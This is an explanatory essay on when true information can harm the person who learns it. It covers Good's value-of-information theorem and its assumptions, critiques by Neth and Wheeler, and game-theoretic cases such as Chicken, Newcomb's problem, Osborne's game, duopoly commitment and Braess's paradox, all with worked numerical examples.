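# When Knowing More Makes Things Worse: Harmful Information, Manipulation and the Decision Whether to Learn

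## How a true fact can hurt the person who learns it

Learning something true can do real damage, and a sensible person may pay to stay ignorant. Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, anything that chooses) should act when it is unsure what will happen. One of its best-known results, a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, shows that under certain assumptions free information does not, on average, leave an agent worse off, because the agent can disregard a fact that proves useless. Those assumptions sometimes fail, and a true fact can then harm the agent who learns it.

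The game of Chicken is a simple example. Two drivers speed towards each other on a straight road. Whoever swerves first loses, and if neither swerves they crash. One driver wrenches off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. He can no longer turn, so she swerves, because losing is better than dying. She has made no mistake and believes nothing false, but she loses because she saw what he did. If she had been looking elsewhere and he had known it, he might not have dared to throw away the wheel, since he would have been unable to turn and she would have driven on unaware.

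Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) credit the general point to the economist Thomas Schelling in *Information Avoidance*, their survey of why people choose not to know things. A player who moves first and announces the move is trying to influence the player who moves second. The move cannot influence the second player if she has committed herself to not observing it.

### Choosing alone

An *act* is something the agent can do. A *state* is a way the world might be, and an act and a state together determine an *outcome*. *Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

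The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates these ideas with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. As invented numbers, let passing be worth 10, let the effort of studying subtract 2, and let studying raise the chance of passing from 30 to 80 per cent. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study. He could instead reason that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and decide not to study. That reasoning is flawed because he treats the result as settled when studying changes its probability.

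This is *act-state dependence*, meaning that what a person does, including whether they look, changes how probable the states are. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* follows the traditional remedy of describing the problem with states that don't depend on the acts. That is harder to do when the act is finding something out and someone else is watching.

An agent who learns something must also revise its probabilities. Under the standard rule, *conditionalization*, an agent who learns E should replace its probability for each claim with its earlier probability for that claim given E. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, the morning is dark on 40 per cent, and both happen on 24 per cent. Someone who sees a dark morning should raise the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. After a bright morning, the probability of rain should fall to 0.06 / 0.6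 = 0.1.

Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −2 and getting wet has a utility of −10. Without looking at the sky, it is better to carry the umbrella, which has an expected utility of −2, than to leave it at home, which has an expected utility of −3. After looking, the best plan is to carry it on dark mornings and leave it at home on bright ones, for an expected utility of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.4. A plan like this, which assigns an action to each thing one might learn, is a *policy*. The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus that of choosing without learning it, here −1.4 − (−2) = 0.6. Knowledge does so well in this example because looking at the sky does not affect the weather.

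### Choosing among others

When several people choose at once, each has to guess what the others will do. A player's *best response* is the action that gives that player the best outcome, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which everyone is making a best response to everyone else. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* puts this informally: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs about the others' choices, and those beliefs are correct. Chicken has two such equilibria in which neither driver leaves the choice to chance, as Jason Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment*. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. A driver who throws out the steering wheel selects the equilibrium in which the other driver swerves.

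The driver who throws away his steering wheel makes a *commitment*, binding himself to a later act even if he would then prefer otherwise. Ignorance can also serve as a commitment, but Golman and colleagues point out that a player who avoids information can commit only to what would be best given her earlier beliefs. They illustrate this limit with the trust game, in which one player hands over an investment and the other decides whether to return any of it. The receiver cannot reassure the investor by staying ignorant, because keeping the money was already his best choice.

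Commitments depend on what people know about one another, and to analyze them game theorists need a stronger notion than everyone knowing the same thing. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) imagines a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may still think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

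Knowing a fact, having others know that one knows it, and acting on it can each do harm without the others. An experiment by Poulsen and Roos, described by Golman and colleagues, separates the first two. Two players each demanded a share of a sum of money. If the demands added up to no more than the whole, both got what they had asked for; otherwise both got nothing. The second mover could first decide whether to see the first mover's demand. A second mover who is known to look is exposed to a large demand, because she must then settle for what is left or get nothing. If she does not look, the two are in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the natural outcome. When the decision to look was public, over 80 per cent of second movers declined after some practice rounds; when it was private, over 80 per cent looked. Knowing the demand was useful to the second mover, but she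 was harmed if the first mover was aware that she would know it.

The harm to the driver who saw the wheel fly out depends just as much on her being free to act on what she saw. She could still have driven straight, but her best response was to swerve. If she had committed beforehand to driving straight whatever she saw, and the other driver had known this, he could not have exploited her ability to see the wheel. She would have done worst if she had failed to see it and he had not known that, because he would have thrown it away expecting her to notice, and they would have collided.

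### Newcomb's problem

A *predictor* is an agent that forecasts another's choice better than chance and acts on the forecast before the choice is made. An old friend who books the restaurant you were going to suggest is a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised the purest example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

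| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice disagree here. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and so weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so under EDT the agent should take one box and leave the thousand dollars.

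Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses the act that would cause the best results in expectation. The agent's choice cannot change the prediction, which was made earlier. If p is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent should take both.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Defenders of CDT answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor would be wise to develop a disposition to take one box, but still hold that taking one box is irrational once the boxes are on the table. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to assess the single act or the disposition it comes from.

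The same problem can arise without a fantastic predictor. Suppose two people who think exactly alike, and know it, are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate with the other. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other chooses. Each person's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too, but it has no effect on the other's choice.

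Newcomb's problem matters for the value of information, even though its standard form contains no harmful fact because the agent learns nothing before choosing. A predictor that can forecast a choice made in ignorance may also be able to forecast what the agent would do after learning a particular fact, and set up the situation based on that forecast.

### Four routes to harm

Learning a true fact most familiarly hurts a person when other people react to their knowing it, as in the game of Chicken. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who chooses not to ask the members whether they would accept management's first offer. If he had asked, management might have guessed that he knew how little the members would settle for. Because he really doesn't know, his uncertainty is credible. Predictors also fit here, except that they react before the person learns the fact.

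A fact can also harm the person who learns it without anyone else's involvement, by leading her to make a choice that she now thinks would be worse. Someone who knows that nicotine is addictive and overestimates the dangers of smoking may prefer not to see the true figures, for fear that they would tempt her to start. Woolley and Risen tested a milder temptation in a study that Golman and colleagues summarize. They offered museum visitors a free bet on a student's grade that would pay between $0 and $25, and let them find out the exact amount before deciding whether to take it. When the bet paid out only if the student did badly, 57.8 per cent preferred not to know the amount, compared with 42.9 per cent when it paid out if the student did well. The gap fits the idea that some visitors wanted to avoid being tempted by a bet they would find distasteful to accept. But many also avoided the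 information when there was little to resist, so temptation may not explain all of the avoidance.

In other cases, a true fact hurts the person who learns it because someone chose it to steer her decision. A car dealer may accurately list every repair that a rival's model has needed and leave out the repairs to his own. Each item is true, but a buyer who takes the list for a fair sample will choose badly. She can partly protect herself by asking why she is hearing these facts and not others, if she knows enough about the dealer to answer. The driver who throws his steering wheel out in full view is another example, since he created the fact and made it visible to influence the other driver.

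The last way a fact can do harm is through other people, who may use it even if the learner never does. Someone who learns the recipe for a poison may never make it but still write the recipe down, repeat it, or let slip that it works. A risk that arises from the spread of true information is called an *information hazard*. Because the people harmed may be strangers, an agent can judge its own interests perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether to learn a fact or share it.

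### Facts that are only unpleasant to know

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld describe a taxi driver who threatens to reveal the ending of the mystery play his passenger is on the way to see. She would gladly pay him to keep quiet, because knowing who did it would ruin her evening. The knowledge would hurt her even though nobody would react to her having it and it would not make any of her later decisions worse.

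Golman and colleagues distinguish between information that affects utility directly, through how it feels to know or anticipate something, and information that affects it later, by changing a decision. Expectant parents who ask not to hear their baby's sex are avoiding a direct effect. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff on testing for two incurable herpes viruses, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid the result for one virus, and 16 per cent did so for the other, which most participants considered more serious. Many of those who did so were probably avoiding a direct effect too.

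Feelings of this kind are part of welfare, and Golman and colleagues insist that they should count. But they raise no special difficulty for the theory of choice. If hearing the ending would spoil the passenger's pleasure in the play, she can weigh that loss against whatever she would gain from hearing it. Cases are harder when knowing does no harm in itself and the agent still ends up worse off.

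A person who dreads a fact will avoid it in private as readily as in public, whereas the bargainers in Poulsen and Roos's experiment mostly looked when nobody could tell. Comparing private and public choices therefore distinguishes dread from strategy towards other people, but not from self-control, because someone who is afraid of being tempted also has reason to look away when alone.

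## The theorem that free information never hurts, and what it assumes

An agent who chooses alone, with no temptation or bad news to fear, seems to have no reason to refuse free information. In 1967 I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent who maximizes expected utility does at least as well, in expectation, by looking at free information before choosing as by choosing at once. The agent does strictly better if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. This holds on average, but not in every case. A good test can still give a wrong answer and leave the person who trusted it worse off than if she had never seen the result.

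Suppose a hiker finds a well. Drinking is worth 10 to her if the water is safe and −100 if it is contaminated, walking on is worth 0, and she puts the probability of contamination at 0.05. Drinking has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, so without further information she should drink. If she has a free test that is always right, she can drink when the water is safe and walk on when it is not, for an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. The test is worth the difference, 5, because it has a 0.05 chance of saving her from a loss of 100.

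### The proof

Write *a* for an act, *e* for a possible result of looking, and p(e) for the agent's present probability of that result. E[u(a)] is the expected utility of the act now, and E[u(a) | e] is its expected utility once the agent has conditionalized on e. "Max" stands for the highest value that any available act reaches. Good's inequality is:

Σₑ p(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, which is the value of the best act given each result, averaged over the results. The right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The proof takes four lines.

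1. Pick any act b. For every result e, maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ E[u(b) | e], because b is one of the acts the agent could still choose.
2. Multiply both sides by p(e) and add up over all the results: Σₑ p(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ Σₑ p(e) × E[u(b) | e].
3. The right side of line 2 equals E[u(b)], since the expected utilities of b given each result average out to its expected utility now.
4. This holds for any b, so it holds for the act that looks best at present, and for that act E[u(b)] is maxₐ E[u(a)].

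The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. The hiker should drink as long as the probability of contamination is below 1/11, or about 0.09. A test that could only lower her probability to 0.03 or raise it to 0.08 would therefore neither help nor harm her, because she would drink either way.

The statistician L. J. Savage stated the idea behind line 1 in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Someone who looks first can still choose any act available to someone who chooses at once, so "the person is free to ignore the observation", in a remark that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. The hiker can choose to drink regardless of the test result. That policy is worth 4.5, the same as drinking without a test, so her best policy must be worth at least 4.5.

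The idea dates back at least to the 1920s, when the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem, with a diagram, on two manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. For the well, such a diagram would plot the value of the hiker's best uninformed choice against the probability of contamination. This line starts at 10, falls to 0 at a probability of 1/11, and then stays flat because she walks away. The value of choosing after a perfect test is a straight line from 10 at probability 0 to 0 at probability 1. It lies above the first line everywhere except at the two ends, where she is already certain. The gap between the lines is the value of the test. It is 5 at a probability of 0.05 and reaches its maximum, about 9.1, at 1/11, where drinking and walking on have equal expected value.

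Ramsey's own curve was smooth because he imagined an agent who can adjust its act by tiny amounts. Any shift in probability then changes the best act, so in the published version, Ramsey (1990), learning a fact always brings a gain unless the fact is irrelevant. When the agent has only two acts to choose from, as at the well, even a relevant fact can be worth nothing.

Good wanted to justify the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule that one should use all the evidence one has. Graves (1989) points out that Good argued about information the agent already has and then treated the search for new information as the same problem. But searching takes time. The hiker decides now whether to run the test, and she will act later on whatever she believes by then.

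### What has to be true for the theorem to apply

The inequality is undisputed arithmetic, but its left side may not match what would really happen if the agent looked.

| The theorem requires that | At the well, this fails if |
|---|---|
| looking costs nothing | the laboratory charges a fee |
| the same acts remain available afterwards | the well runs dry while the hiker waits |
| looking does not change the states | the sampling bucket is dirty and contaminates the water |
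| the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act | the hiker may panic and take a clean result for a warning |
| the agent's preferences stay the same | the sight of the well puts her off well water for good |
| the agent has precise probabilities | she can only put the risk somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent |

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, follows Good in calling information free when learning it changes only the agent's probabilities, and leaves the available acts and the utilities of the outcomes the same. This definition excludes the cases of the fee, the dry well and the sudden disgust.

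Skyrms illustrates other failures with stranger cases. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A prisoner expects his captor to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst act available.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add a technical condition on how the agent spreads its probabilities over infinitely many possibilities. The condition makes no difference when there are only finitely many. The theorem also assumes that the results the agent might learn form a *partition*, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Neth notes that several philosophers, including Salow and Ahmed, doubt that learning always fits this pattern.

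*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* illustrates the difficulty with a reader who would rather have a crime novel than a biography, but who can first read a plot summary that names the villain. If the butler did it and she doesn't know, she can still enjoy the novel. If she reads the summary, she learns both that the butler did it and that she now knows this, and the second fact spoils the book. When the possible results of reading the summary include her own knowledge, each one implies that she has read it, so together they leave out the case in which she hasn't. A defender of the theorem can answer that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, so the summary changed her options and was not free.

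### Looking that changes what is there

According to Wheeler, the standard answer to every apparent exception is that looking had a hidden downside, and that once the agent counts it, she faces an ordinary trade-off between that downside and a better choice. This answer is most convincing when looking at something disturbs it.

London and Mohseni credit the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with isolating act-state dependence as a source of failure in its own right. In an invented example of how it can do harm, looking lowers the probability of a favourable state from 0.75 to 0.60. A risky act yields a utility of 1 if that state holds and 0 otherwise, while a safe act yields 0.2 in either case. An agent who does not look should take the risky act, for an expected utility of 0.75. An agent who looks learns for certain which state holds, and can switch to the safe act if it is the unfavourable one.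 But because looking has made the favourable state less likely, her expected utility is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 0.07 lower than if she had not looked.

The disturbance lowers the value of the risky act by 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.60. Seeing the result then recovers 0.08, because she can avoid the risky act when it would fail, so her net loss is 0.07. Good's theorem still holds after the disturbance, since she is then better off seeing the result than not seeing it. The proof fails here at line 3, which uses the same probabilities for the results whether or not the agent looks.

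The example therefore limits the theorem's scope without refuting it. "Hidden cost" is a fair name for the 0.15, but the name doesn't help anyone find it. Someone who checks only whether a test takes money or time will miss it. It is hardest to find when the state that shifts is another person's choice, as in a game by Martin Osborne that Wheeler uses to show that an informed player can do worse.

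### Agents who may not update correctly

Neth's objection concerns a person who may reason badly after looking. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that they will conditionalize, not just to do so in fact, because the left side of the inequality is the value of looking if the agent responds to every possible result by conditionalizing and then choosing well. Neth calls this certainty *Immodesty* and its absence *Modesty*.

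There are good reasons to be modest. A stroke could damage a person's reasoning, and psychologists have documented errors that most people make, such as ignoring how common a condition is when they interpret a test for it. If someone conditionalizes and is certain that she always will, even learning that she had swallowed a drug that impairs reasoning could not make her doubt it, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Neth accepts that people ought to conditionalize, but claims that someone can agree, and even conditionalize every time, without being sure that she will.

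In his first example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. Either bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so she should decline. Before deciding, she may see the first toss. If she reasons well, seeing it will make no difference. But she gives some probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, which would leave her 90 per cent sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet that she now regards as a mistake. Seeing the first toss therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, because it might lead her to bet and cannot improve her decision.

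In Neth's second example, unlike the first, Ann can learn something useful from the first toss. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that the second toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the first. She can decline to bet, make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she makes the modest bet on a repeat, worth 1/3 of a dollar. If she overreacts, which has probability ε, she makes the reckless bet, worth −$2 by her present probabilities. Looking is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. Neth supposes that overreacting raises her confidence in a repeat to 90 per cent, but at that figure both bets are worth $0.80, so her confidence must be slightly higher for the example to work.

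The well example shows how likely the hiker must be to act wrongly on the test result before she is better off without it. Suppose she has a probability q of doing the reverse of what the result recommends, drinking if the test finds contamination and walking on if it does not. Her expected utility when she does this is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = −5. Her overall expected utility with the test is therefore 9.5(1 − q) − 5q = 9.5 − 14.5q. Without the test it is 4.5, so the test is worth 5 − 14.5q. This is negative only when q is above about 0.345, so a hiker who expects to reverse the result one time in ten should still run the test.

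Neth also proves, more generally, that if there is any chance an agent will not conditionalize, then there is some choice in which free information makes her worse off in expectation. The proof works by setting the stakes so that the mistake leads to a bad choice. Suppose that after some result Ann ought to give a claim a probability of 0.5, but there is a small chance she will give it 0.6. She is offered a bet that wins 1 if the claim is true and loses 1.25 if it is false. The bet is void unless the result occurs. At 0.5 the bet is worth −0.125, so she should refuse it, but at 0.6 it looks worth +0.1, so she would accept. Without the information she would decline the bet and lose nothing.

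The proof assumes that her errors don't tend to track the truth. A clairvoyant who departs from conditionalization because she can foresee the next toss would do better by departing from it. Neth shows that, under the same assumption, doubt about one's updating can never raise the value of information. The general result is also limited, because although there is a harmful choice for every modest agent, she may never face it. The well example shows that information can still be worth having despite considerable doubt if the benefit is large.

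Skyrms shows that the theorem does not require strict conditionalization. It also holds when an observation only shifts someone's probabilities, as when she glimpses the water in bad light and cannot put into words what she saw, provided that she trusts the process. To trust it, her current probability for a claim, on the supposition that her later probability for it will be 0.9, must also be 0.9. Ann fails this condition because, on the supposition that the gambler's fallacy will make her 90 per cent sure of tails, she still thinks that tails has a probability of 0.5.

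A defender could count the −ε/2 from Ann's possible mistake as a hidden cost, but Neth replies that the information is free in Good's sense because it changes only her probabilities, not her options or utilities. If every bad effect of a change in probabilities counts as a cost, the claim that free information never hurts becomes true by definition and is no help in deciding whether to learn. Neth's argument is consistent with the inequality, but it refutes the principle that people usually draw from it, that a rational agent may always accept free information, unless rationality requires certainty about one's own future reasoning. Neth's reasons for doubting that requirement seem strong.

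Neth thinks that modesty explains some everyday avoidance of information. A patient who learns that a marker in her blood has risen but is still in the normal range may mistake random variation for a trend and ask for tests she doesn't need. An investor who checks his shares every day may trade on small movements that he would have told himself beforehand to ignore. A teacher who knows that a student got an A on the last essay may give that grade too much weight when marking the next one. In each case the person could say beforehand how much the information should count, but has reason to fear giving it more weight once it arrives. Neth admits that he has no conclusive argument that this is why people avoid information, and other explanations, such as dread of bad news, fit some of the same behaviour.

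### Probabilities that spread out

Wheeler's counterexample drops the assumption of precise probabilities, without any lapse of reasoning or disturbance of the world. He says that he would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup, and would not sell it for less than 90 if he owned it. Between those prices he would neither buy nor sell. A range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 fits his attitude better than any single number.

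Suppose someone also tosses a fair coin, which has no influence on the football. The coin and the team *agree* if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany does not win. If g is the probability that Germany wins, the probability of agreement is g/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1/2. The g cancels out, so this holds however unsure one is about Germany's chances.

If the coin lands heads, the two agree only if Germany wins, and the probability of that could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it lands tails, they agree only if Germany doesn't win, and the range is the same. Seeing the coin turns a precise probability into a very vague one, whichever way it lands. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

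Wheeler borrows an example from Seidenfeld in which dilation does harm. The agent can take a bet that pays her 1 euro if the coin and the team agree and loses her 1 euro if they don't, or she can accept a certain loss of 50 cents. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0, so it is clearly better than losing 50 cents. To choose after seeing the toss, she needs a rule for ranges of probabilities. Wheeler uses *maximin*, which selects the act whose worst expected value over the whole range is highest. The bet's worst expected value is now 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.80, so she takes the certain loss of 50 cents. She knows before the toss that she will do this whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by the standards she holds then, she should prefer not to see the result.

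Savage's remark suggests that the agent could ignore the coin and bet as she would have before. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant, and that ignoring it avoids dilation. However, an agent who applies maximin to her updated probabilities does not ignore what she has seen. If she ranked whole policies before the toss, she would put "bet whatever the coin shows" first, because its expected value is 0 for every probability in her range, but she abandons that policy after the toss.

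The harm therefore depends on maximin as well as on the vague probabilities. A more permissive rule would allow any act that is best according to at least one probability in the range. Under that rule she could keep the bet, because it is still worth 0 if the probability of agreement is one half, but she would not have to.

The hidden-cost reply has little support here, because the toss does not affect the football, the options stay the same, and the agent expects to follow her own rules perfectly. One could call the loss of precision a cost, but it costs her 50 cents only because of the rule she uses to choose.

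Wheeler finds no mathematical mistake in the theorem, but he concludes that it applies less widely than many decision theorists maintain. He also concludes that Osborne was wrong to hold that more information can make someone worse off only in games. Others draw the opposite lesson from cases like this one. Neth reports that several theorists object to any theory of choice that permits refusing free information, and that they use this objection to defend expected utility theory with precise probabilities against its rivals.

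Neth's own argument weakens that defence, because Ann has precise probabilities and maximizes expected utility, yet she too should sometimes refuse to look. Anyone who wants to keep the objection to vague probabilities has to find a difference between the two cases. One difference is that Ann refuses the information because she might make a mistake with it, while the football bettor would lose 50 cents by following her theory exactly.

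## When other players know what you know

In the last examples, learning something harmed a person because of how she herself would respond to it. In a game, she can reason perfectly from precise probabilities and still be harmed by learning, because other people respond too. She remains free to ignore what she has learned, but the other players act on what they expect her to do. If they know that she has the information and would benefit from using it, they will expect her to use it.

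### Osborne's two-state game

In the game by Martin Osborne that Wheeler discusses, two players choose at the same time. Player 1 chooses T or B, and Player 2 chooses L, M or R. Their payoffs depend on which of two equally likely states holds. The table lists Player 1's payoff first, and ε is a positive number smaller than 1/2.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 chooses T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
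| State 1, Player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Player 1 chooses T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

L gives Player 2 the same payoff in both states, while R is a bet on state 1 and M a bet on state 2. Player 1 does well from B only if Player 2 chooses L.

Suppose that neither player knows the state.

1. If Player 1 chooses T, L gives Player 2 a payoff of 2ε, while M and R each give her 3ε half the time, or 1.5ε on average. If he chooses B, L gives her 2, and M and R give her 1.5 on average. L is therefore best for her whatever he does.
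2. Player 1 can work this out. Against L, B gives him 2 and T gives him 1, so he chooses B.
3. Both players get 2.

Now suppose that Player 2 alone knows the state, and that Player 1 knows this.

1. In state 1, R gives her 3ε against T, where L would give her 2ε, and 3 against B, where L would give her 2. She should choose R whatever he does.
2. In state 2, M is best for her in the same way.
3. Player 1 does not know which of these she will choose, but he can rule out L.
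4. Without L, B always gives him 0 and T gives him 1, so he chooses T.
5. Player 2 gets 3ε, which is less than 1.5. If ε is 0.1, her payoff has fallen from 2 to 0.3.

Player 1 also loses, since his payoff falls from 2 to 1. Both would be better off if she ignored the state and chose L, but she cannot make him believe that she will. If he did believe it, he would choose B, and she could then get 3 by using what she knows. University of Helsinki's *Game theory lecture 6* (2006) presents the game under the heading "Information may hurt", but the information itself is good for her. Her payoffs in the four possible cases show this:

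| | Player 1 thinks she does not know the state | Player 1 thinks she knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know it | 2 | 2ε |
| She knows it | 3 | 3ε |

Whatever Player 1 believes, she does better if she knows the state. She loses because he believes that she knows it.

Wheeler compares the game to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analyzed in 1970. To use invented numbers, suppose half the cars are good, worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to the dealer, and half are bad, worth 4 to a buyer and 2 to the dealer. If nobody can tell them apart, a car is worth 7 to a buyer on average and 5 to the dealer, so they can trade at 6. If the dealer can tell them apart and buyers know it, buyers will realize that he would sell only the bad cars at 6. No buyer will then pay more than 4, and the good cars will go unsold. Dealers solved the problem by certifying their cars and offering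 warranties, but Wheeler notes that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also have worked.

### A firm that sees its rival's output

In a duopoly, two firms supply a whole market. Suppose they make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts they produce. The first firm earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both owners choose their amounts at the same time, each choice must be the best response to the other, so each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

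Now one owner chooses his quantity first and cannot change it, and the other sees it before choosing hers. If he produces q₁, her best response is to produce (12 − q₁)/2. The price is then also (12 − q₁)/2, so he earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest when he produces 6. She produces 3, and the price falls to 3. He earns 18 and she earns 9.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that choosing at the same time is equivalent to her choosing second without seeing what he did. She therefore earns 9 instead of 16 only because she has more information. She "cannot credibly ignore it", because once he has produced 6, she would earn 8 by still producing 4 and 9 by cutting back to 3. Good's proof again fails at line 3, because the probability that he produces 6 depends on whether she looks.

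Changing what she does and what he expects separately gives six cases:

| What she does | What he expects | His output | Her output | Her profit | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | She will not look | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Looks | She will look and adjust | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Looks in secret | She will not look | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Does not look | She will look and adjust | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
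| Looks, but has bound herself to produce 4 | She will produce 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Looks, but has secretly bound herself to produce 4 | She will look and adjust | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Looking secretly does not reduce her profit, and it gives her some protection. If he produced 6 by mistake, she could cut back to 3 and earn 9 instead of 8. She does worse when he wrongly thinks that she is looking. He then produces 6, expecting her to cut back, but she produces 4 because she doesn't know what he has done, and the price drops to 2.

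If she can bind herself to produce 4 whatever she sees, and he knows it, he gains nothing by producing more than 4, so seeing his output does her no harm. Her profit falls below 16 exactly when he expects her to see his output and adjust to it. A blackmailer relies on the same expectation about his victim. An owner who can bind herself might prefer to commit to 6 instead, which is how commitment races start.

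Her view of his output may also be imperfect. Suppose he can produce only 6 or 4, she can produce only 3 or 4, and she has a small chance of misreading his output. If she is sure that he will produce 6 but seems to see 4, she will assume she misread it and produce 3 anyway. But then he should produce 4, which would earn him 20 instead of 18, so she was wrong to be sure. In the only equilibrium where neither of them chooses at random, both produce 4, because a little noise makes it credible that she will ignore what she sees. This is a simple case of a result by the economist Kyle Bagwell, which Bertschinger and colleagues discuss.

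The protection is less reliable than this suggests, because in other equilibria both players choose partly at random. If she misreads his output 1 per cent of the time, then in one of these equilibria he produces 6 in 99 per cent of cases. She gives way whenever she seems to see 6, and about half the time when she seems to see 4. She is then almost as badly off as if she saw his output perfectly.

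### Which games punish knowledge

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost every game has some form of negative value of information. They describe a game by a list of numbers, such as the error rates of the players' signals, and ask how small changes in those numbers affect the amount of information in a player's signal and her expected utility in equilibrium. Each of these two quantities rises fastest in a particular direction of change. Unless the two directions are exactly the same, some small change will give her more information but less utility. The directions are rarely the same when several numbers can vary.

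The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it also applies to people who choose alone. Suppose a risky act gains 1 in one state and loses 2 in another, equally likely state, while a safe act always yields 0. A test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either state is worth 0.35 to someone who follows it. Another test always recognizes the good state but mistakes the bad state for it 18 per cent of the time. By the usual measure, this second test carries more information, 0.64 bits against 0.53, but it is worth only 0.32. Its errors all lead to a loss of 2, while some of the first test's errors only miss a gain of 1, and the number of bits does not reflect that difference.

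The statistician David Blackwell proved that someone choosing alone cannot gain from having random errors added to her test results. These two tests don't contradict his result, because neither is the other with errors added. The theorem by Bertschinger and colleagues therefore covers two different cases. In one, a signal becomes more informative about the wrong matters. In the other, which occurs only in games, a signal provokes a harmful response from others.

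They also find that when a game has more adjustable numbers than players, some small change will usually give a player more information and make everyone worse off. The exception is a game in which one player's loss is always another's gain. They illustrate harm to everyone with a variant of Braess's paradox, a puzzle about road traffic. Each morning, 4,000 drivers go to work by one of two routes. Each route has a stretch that takes 45 minutes and a stretch that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and the trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then a 4-minute shortcut opens between the two stretches that slow with traffic. Every driver now does best to use both of those stretches, so the trip takes 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes.

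Now suppose that the shortcut is open on only one day in ten. Drivers who cannot tell in advance keep to their 65-minute trips, because trying the shortcut would take 66.5 minutes on average. If everyone knows each morning whether it is open, the average rises to 0.1 × 84 + 0.9 × 65 = 66.9 minutes. This harm has a different source from the follower's. On an open day each driver should take the shortcut whatever the others do, so the jam would form even if each driver believed that nobody else knew. A driver who alone knew it was open would get to work in 44 minutes that day.

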